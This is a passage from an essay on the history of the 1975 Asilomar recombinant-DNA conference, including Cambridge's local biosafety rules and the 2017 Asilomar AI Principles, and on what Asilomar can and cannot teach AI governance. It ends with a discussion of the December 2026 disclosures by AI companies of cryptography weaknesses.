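Whether the technology proved safe is a different question from whether the decision was justified at the time. Defending Asilomar, Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the conference must ignore both the absence of accidents since then and the benefits that followed, because the participants could not have known about either. The same rule has to apply to the relaxation. The millions of harmless experiments that Berg and Singer cite are excellent evidence that the relaxation did little damage, but most of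 them came too late to justify it.

By this standard, the failure of the legislation is harder to defend than the easing of the K-12 rules. The legislation was mainly meant to cover companies, which the NIH could not bind. An expert opinion that K-12 would not cause epidemics had little bearing on whether companies should be free to ignore rules that universities had to follow.

The committee's handling of one proposal in December 1979 also counts against leaving such judgements to specialists. Scientists wanted to clone pieces of the foot-and-mouth virus and ship them across the country to a commercial laboratory in South San Francisco. The committee heard that the last American outbreak had been in 1929. After the vote, Krimsky, by then a lay member, told the others about a 1978 outbreak near the one institution that worked with the virus.

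### How strict local rules helped an industry

Wright's second claim fits poorly with what happened in Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT, where the technology won acceptance through public rules rather than an expert meeting. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how a local newspaper reported in June 1976 that Harvard planned to build a laboratory with the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called hearings, and the city stopped the research while a board of residents studied it.

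The board included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians and a businessman. Park and Thacher report that it heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. In January 1977 it recommended that the work go ahead under extra conditions. The city's ordinance banned the most dangerous category of experiment and set up a municipal biohazards committee. Time's *Doomsday* described the new standards as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. They still annoyed David Baltimore, who told MIT's provost that they blocked work the NIH would have allowed.

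Companies at first considered avoiding Cambridge. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, an investor warned about the local committee. But Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noticed that neighbouring towns had no settled rules and might ban the work at any moment, whereas Cambridge had already resolved its dispute. The city had accidentally repealed its 1977 ordinance, and Biogen helped to bring it back. The company agreed to sterilise its waste and pay for inspections, but resisted an annual review of its permit. The council passed the new version in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

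Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had just met opposition in neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules. When the firm chose a building there, 200 residents came to discuss the plan and the city considered banning the work. The firm gave up on Somerville, met more protests in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had passed their own rules, often with encouragement from the industry. Lenders also liked the rules, and asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approvals.

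This supports Wright's idea that an approved procedure can itself win acceptance. Like Asilomar, the residents' board dealt only with safety, saying that the philosophical issues were beyond its charge. But Cambridge let outsiders judge the experts, and the result served the industry better than Somerville's lack of rules. Scheffler points out that even Wright assumed scientists needed light regulation. For a company borrowing money to build a laboratory, stable rules were often more important.

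Financial need also helped persuade Cambridge to accept the technology. The city had lost much of its manufacturing, and a state tax limit passed in 1980 made new businesses more attractive. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled that before a public hearing Vellucci told him, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company to come. On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. The following year Vellucci attended the opening of Biogen's pilot plant and joked that the company's treasurer was already on the way to city hall with the taxes.

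## What the argument means for citing Asilomar in AI governance

### From recombinant DNA to the Asilomar AI Principles

People tried versions of Asilomar for synthetic biology, geoengineering and the editing of human embryos before applying it to AI. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded by entrepreneurs and academics three years earlier, brought AI researchers, company leaders and some lawyers, economists and philosophers to the same conference grounds in Pacific Grove. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes an invitation-only meeting that lasted two and a half days. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 voluntary guidelines for AI research, development and commercial use that thousands of people and organisations have signed.

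FLI sorted the 2017 principles under research issues, ethics and values, and long-term issues. They include creating beneficial rather than undirected intelligence, healthy exchanges between researchers and policymakers, and benefits for as many people as possible. They cover far more subjects than Berg's committee allowed in 1975, but they are much less specific. A biologist in 1976 could look up the containment required for a particular experiment, but a company can't use the 2017 principles to determine whether it may train a particular model.

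In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The letter cited one of the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, that advanced AI should be planned for with care in proportion to its effects. More than 30,000 people signed, but no general pause followed.

The biologists had done things in the opposite order, stopping first and then meeting to write rules. They were postponing experiments they wanted to do themselves, and they could turn to the NIH, which paid for most of the research, to enforce what they agreed. FLI doesn't train AI models, so it was asking other people to stop, and it had no funder like the NIH to enforce the request.

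### Grace's three questions

The most careful attempt to draw lessons for AI from Asilomar predates the principles. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) asked how similar the conference was to efforts to prepare for advanced AI, how successful it was, and what else those efforts could learn from it.

Grace chose to compare features that made work on AI safety look unpromising. The danger was new and hard to predict, there was little chance to learn from mistakes, and the remedies were mostly useless if the danger turned out not to exist. Asilomar shared these features to a fair degree, with two differences. Many eminent biologists were worried, and they were dealing with experiments they could already do, while people working on AI risk were preparing for events fifteen or more years away.

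Both differences have shrunk since 2015. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in signing a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The analogy is therefore better now than when Grace examined it, at least in who is worried and how soon they expect trouble.

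Grace finds that the conference met its immediate goals but probably prevented no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace also asks whether the precautions would have been enough if the dangers had been real. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that outcome by about a month.

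This is a demanding test, and Grace doesn't know whether Asilomar would have passed it. She doubts that the participants would have shut down a large part of their field without strong evidence of danger, because many wanted to avoid outside regulation and a significant minority thought nobody should ever constrain science.

That doubt is close to Wright's view of the conference, but Grace reached it without Wright, who has no entry in her reference list. She relies on Krimsky's history, *Genetic Alchemy*, for much of the criticism, and on her interviews with Berg and Baltimore for much of the rest. This probably makes some of her findings too favourable. For example, she reports that companies always followed the NIH guidelines although nothing obliged them to, and Baltimore told her the same. They may well have done so, but she would have read in Wright's book about the drug manufacturers'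 meeting with officials in 1978. Companies had helped to loosen the guidelines, which made them easier to follow.

Grace also counts avoiding regulation as a success for the scientists. She says that whether it was good for society depends on whether scientists or the government should regulate such work, but she does not pursue this further. Wright's argument is largely about that question.

### Blue and Hogan's criticism

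Blue and Hogan apply the criticism of Asilomar to AI. They argue that FLI used its conference and principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They also argue that the process gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over AI policy.

They don't cite Wright either, which is a little surprising, since their references include an article about the 2000 reunion from the same journal and year as her essay. They take their history from Krimsky, Hurlbut and others. The AI debate therefore includes the general complaint about Asilomar but not Wright's comparison of Britain and the United States, the part of her work that best tests that complaint.

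The point about participation applies to the 2017 Asilomar conference almost as well as to the 1975 one. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender, who had all written about the harms of existing computer systems, neither attended the 2017 conference nor signed its principles. The Future of Life Institute published the talks after the conference, when its guests had already settled the agenda.

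Wright objects to an agenda that was too narrow, whereas Blue and Hogan's complaint about longtermism is that FLI let large questions about superintelligence crowd out surveillance, discrimination and other harms that people already suffer. In both cases, the organisers picked a subject on which their own guests were the obvious authorities. If both criticisms are right, experts' preference for narrow technical subjects can't fully explain the problem.

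Blue and Hogan are weakest on the dangers of AI. They wrongly attribute effective altruism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and wrongly define it as a belief in creating wealth. They also treat very capable AI as a distant speculation that distracts from real problems. Two years after they wrote, AI models were finding flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet, so a 2017 meeting about what such systems might do looks more like foresight than a distraction. This doesn't justify how FLI chose its participants, because people can be right about a danger and still have no special claim to decide what everyone should do about it.

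### What "Asilomar worked" could mean

If Wright's argument is even partly correct, anyone who says that Asilomar worked has to say what it achieved, because its record is good by some measures and poor by others.

The best case for citing Asilomar is that it made laboratories safer. Scientists from other fields had been rushing into molecular biology without training in how to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Asilomar forced the newcomers to learn safer methods. Berg and George Church, a Harvard geneticist, both told Grace that better physical precautions were among its most important results. An AI company could make a similar claim if it showed that its engineers had changed how they work, for example by securing their models better against theft, but signing a list of principles would not show that.

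Another possible measure of Asilomar's success is that Congress passed no restrictive law. People who want AI developers to regulate themselves often have this in mind, but it is an awkward precedent for them. The lawyers' warnings about liability pushed the scientists toward restraint, and according to Grace, both attendees and critics say that fear of outside regulation was a large part of the scientists' motive. If so, the threat of law helped produce the restraint, and a government that promised never to legislate on AI would remove one of the conditions under which Asilomar succeeded.

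Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. This is one participant's opinion, given almost forty years later, but he was the conference's chief organiser, and his explanation is much closer to Wright's account of the late 1970s than to the usual story.

Asilomar's effect on public trust is harder to judge. Berg believed that the scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and by letting in many journalists, so that the conference didn't look like "a secretive meeting of scientists". But public anger grew after the conference, and trust in Cambridge owed more to the city's own rules than to Asilomar.

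Asilomar did badly on democratic choice, in the sense of giving people outside the field a say in what the technology was for. Its organisers would reply that they weren't attempting this, which is a fair defence of a conference on biological safety. But it doesn't help someone who offers the conference as a model for governing AI, where many of the disputes are about jobs, surveillance and who will hold power.

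### What carries over to AI companies

The main parallel with Asilomar is that the people developing the technology also define its hazards. AI developers have more power to do this than the biologists had. Any competent bacteriologist could obtain *E. coli* K-12 and test how well it survived, and some got results that contradicted the optimists' claims. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, so they depend on the company for the evidence as well as its interpretation.

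Berg recognized part of this difficulty in his 2008 essay, which Blue and Hogan quote. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late." He was writing about new technologies in general, but private companies do most of the leading work in AI, so by his standard it is already too late to apply the Asilomar model there.

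This may be too pessimistic. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, since they had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply. Biogen's experience in Cambridge also suggests that firms can come to like strict rules. But in both cases a public body had issued the rules, so while the biotechnology industry is a reasonable precedent for companies complying with regulation, it gives little support for letting companies regulate themselves instead.

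The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach now because competition and commercial pressure are greater. In 1975 a few well-known people could telephone most of the laboratories that mattered. There are also few leading AI companies, but each stands to lose a lot of money if it stops while the others continue.

The biologists could loosen their rules as evidence came in because they kept working with the same organism, so what they learned from ten years of work with E. coli K-12 still applied to it. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, and a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. A self-governing AI industry would have to be willing to tighten its rules repeatedly, and Asilomar is not an example of that.

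The charge that the agenda left out values does not carry over in its original form, because the 2017 principles have a section on them. But putting fairness or shared benefit into a document doesn't give anyone outside the meeting a way to insist on it. Vague principles may also legitimate a technology while constraining researchers less than the NIH guidelines did. People could tell when researchers in San Francisco had broken those guidelines, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking a principle of "healthy exchange."

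### When a narrow agenda is right

A good reply to Wright is that when a technical hazard is grave and close, the people who understand it should deal with it first and argue about patents and social purposes afterwards. A broad meeting that ends without agreement doesn't protect anyone from immediate danger. Many people who worry about AI think it is this kind of hazard, and if they are right, Wright's complaint could do harm by slowing down the only people able to act.

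Berg and Baltimore also thought that narrowness was essential, but they told Grace that a conference like theirs suits scientific questions and not moral disputes such as the one over stem cells. She reports that it might work for a borderline question, such as whether scientists should publish dangerous research. Much of AI policy falls outside these limits. Scientists can study how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, but how much of that risk the public should bear for faster progress is not a scientific question, even though the same experts may be in the room when it comes up.

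The reply also conflates limiting the subject with limiting who takes part. The Cambridge board also considered only safety, but its members were residents. Urgency can justify postponing some topics, but it rarely explains why nobody independent can check the developers' claims about the hazard.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

A current case falls almost exactly on Berg and Baltimore's borderline. On 5 December 2026 two leading AI companies issued a "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (the mathematical methods of keeping information secret) that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. The statement doesn't mention Asilomar, but in both cases the developers of a powerful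 technology discovered a hazard, described it to everyone else and proposed what to do.

The companies defined the hazard as flaws in mathematics that "have always existed" and are not an immediate threat to the public. Their remedy is a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, US officials had said that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), which leaves room for an immediate threat to a few targets. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Outsiders can't tell which description is most accurate, because nobody has officially named the affected systems.

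The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. Someone also briefed Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, and its chief executive told people to assume that the two most common kinds of web encryption were affected. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice on the day it came out. Academic cryptographers have been mostly silent. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, said that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them aggressively (NIST, 2026). Soghoian thinks the statement referred to separate research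 that Anthropic had already published, not to the secret findings.

The joint statement leaves out the companies' methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, who will pay for a hurried worldwide replacement of encryption, and on what terms companies should build models that can find such flaws. It doesn't mention a pause in the research, but a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The same sources say the agency has proposed security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and wants the first look at significant findings.

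This is only partly self-governance, because the companies found and described the problem but a government agency seems to be deciding who may study it further. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. In 1975 the NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded the research it was regulating, but it had no use for a dangerous bacterium. The NSA's job includes breaking codes, so a secret weakness in other people's encryption could be valuable to it.

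Asilomar looks open by comparison. The signers of the 1974 letter named the experiments that worried them in a journal anyone could read, and journalists watched the debate the following February. The secrecy in 2026 is easier to justify, since naming a broken method could help attackers before its users have replaced it. Stopping the research also would not remove the danger, because these flaws already existed and another country's researchers might find them, whereas an engineered bacterium does not exist until somebody makes it. A much broader group would probably have given the same narrow technical advice to change the encryption quickly.

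The same excuse does not apply to the rules for future discoveries. People could debate in public who should hear about the next weakness, how long it should stay secret and whether the NSA should be the first to know, without revealing any algorithms. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have the civilian standards institute speak for it instead of the NSA. The NSA has shared its proposals with the companies. One source in Geo News said the government could classify what some cryptographers from outside the United States have written and forbid them to read their own work.
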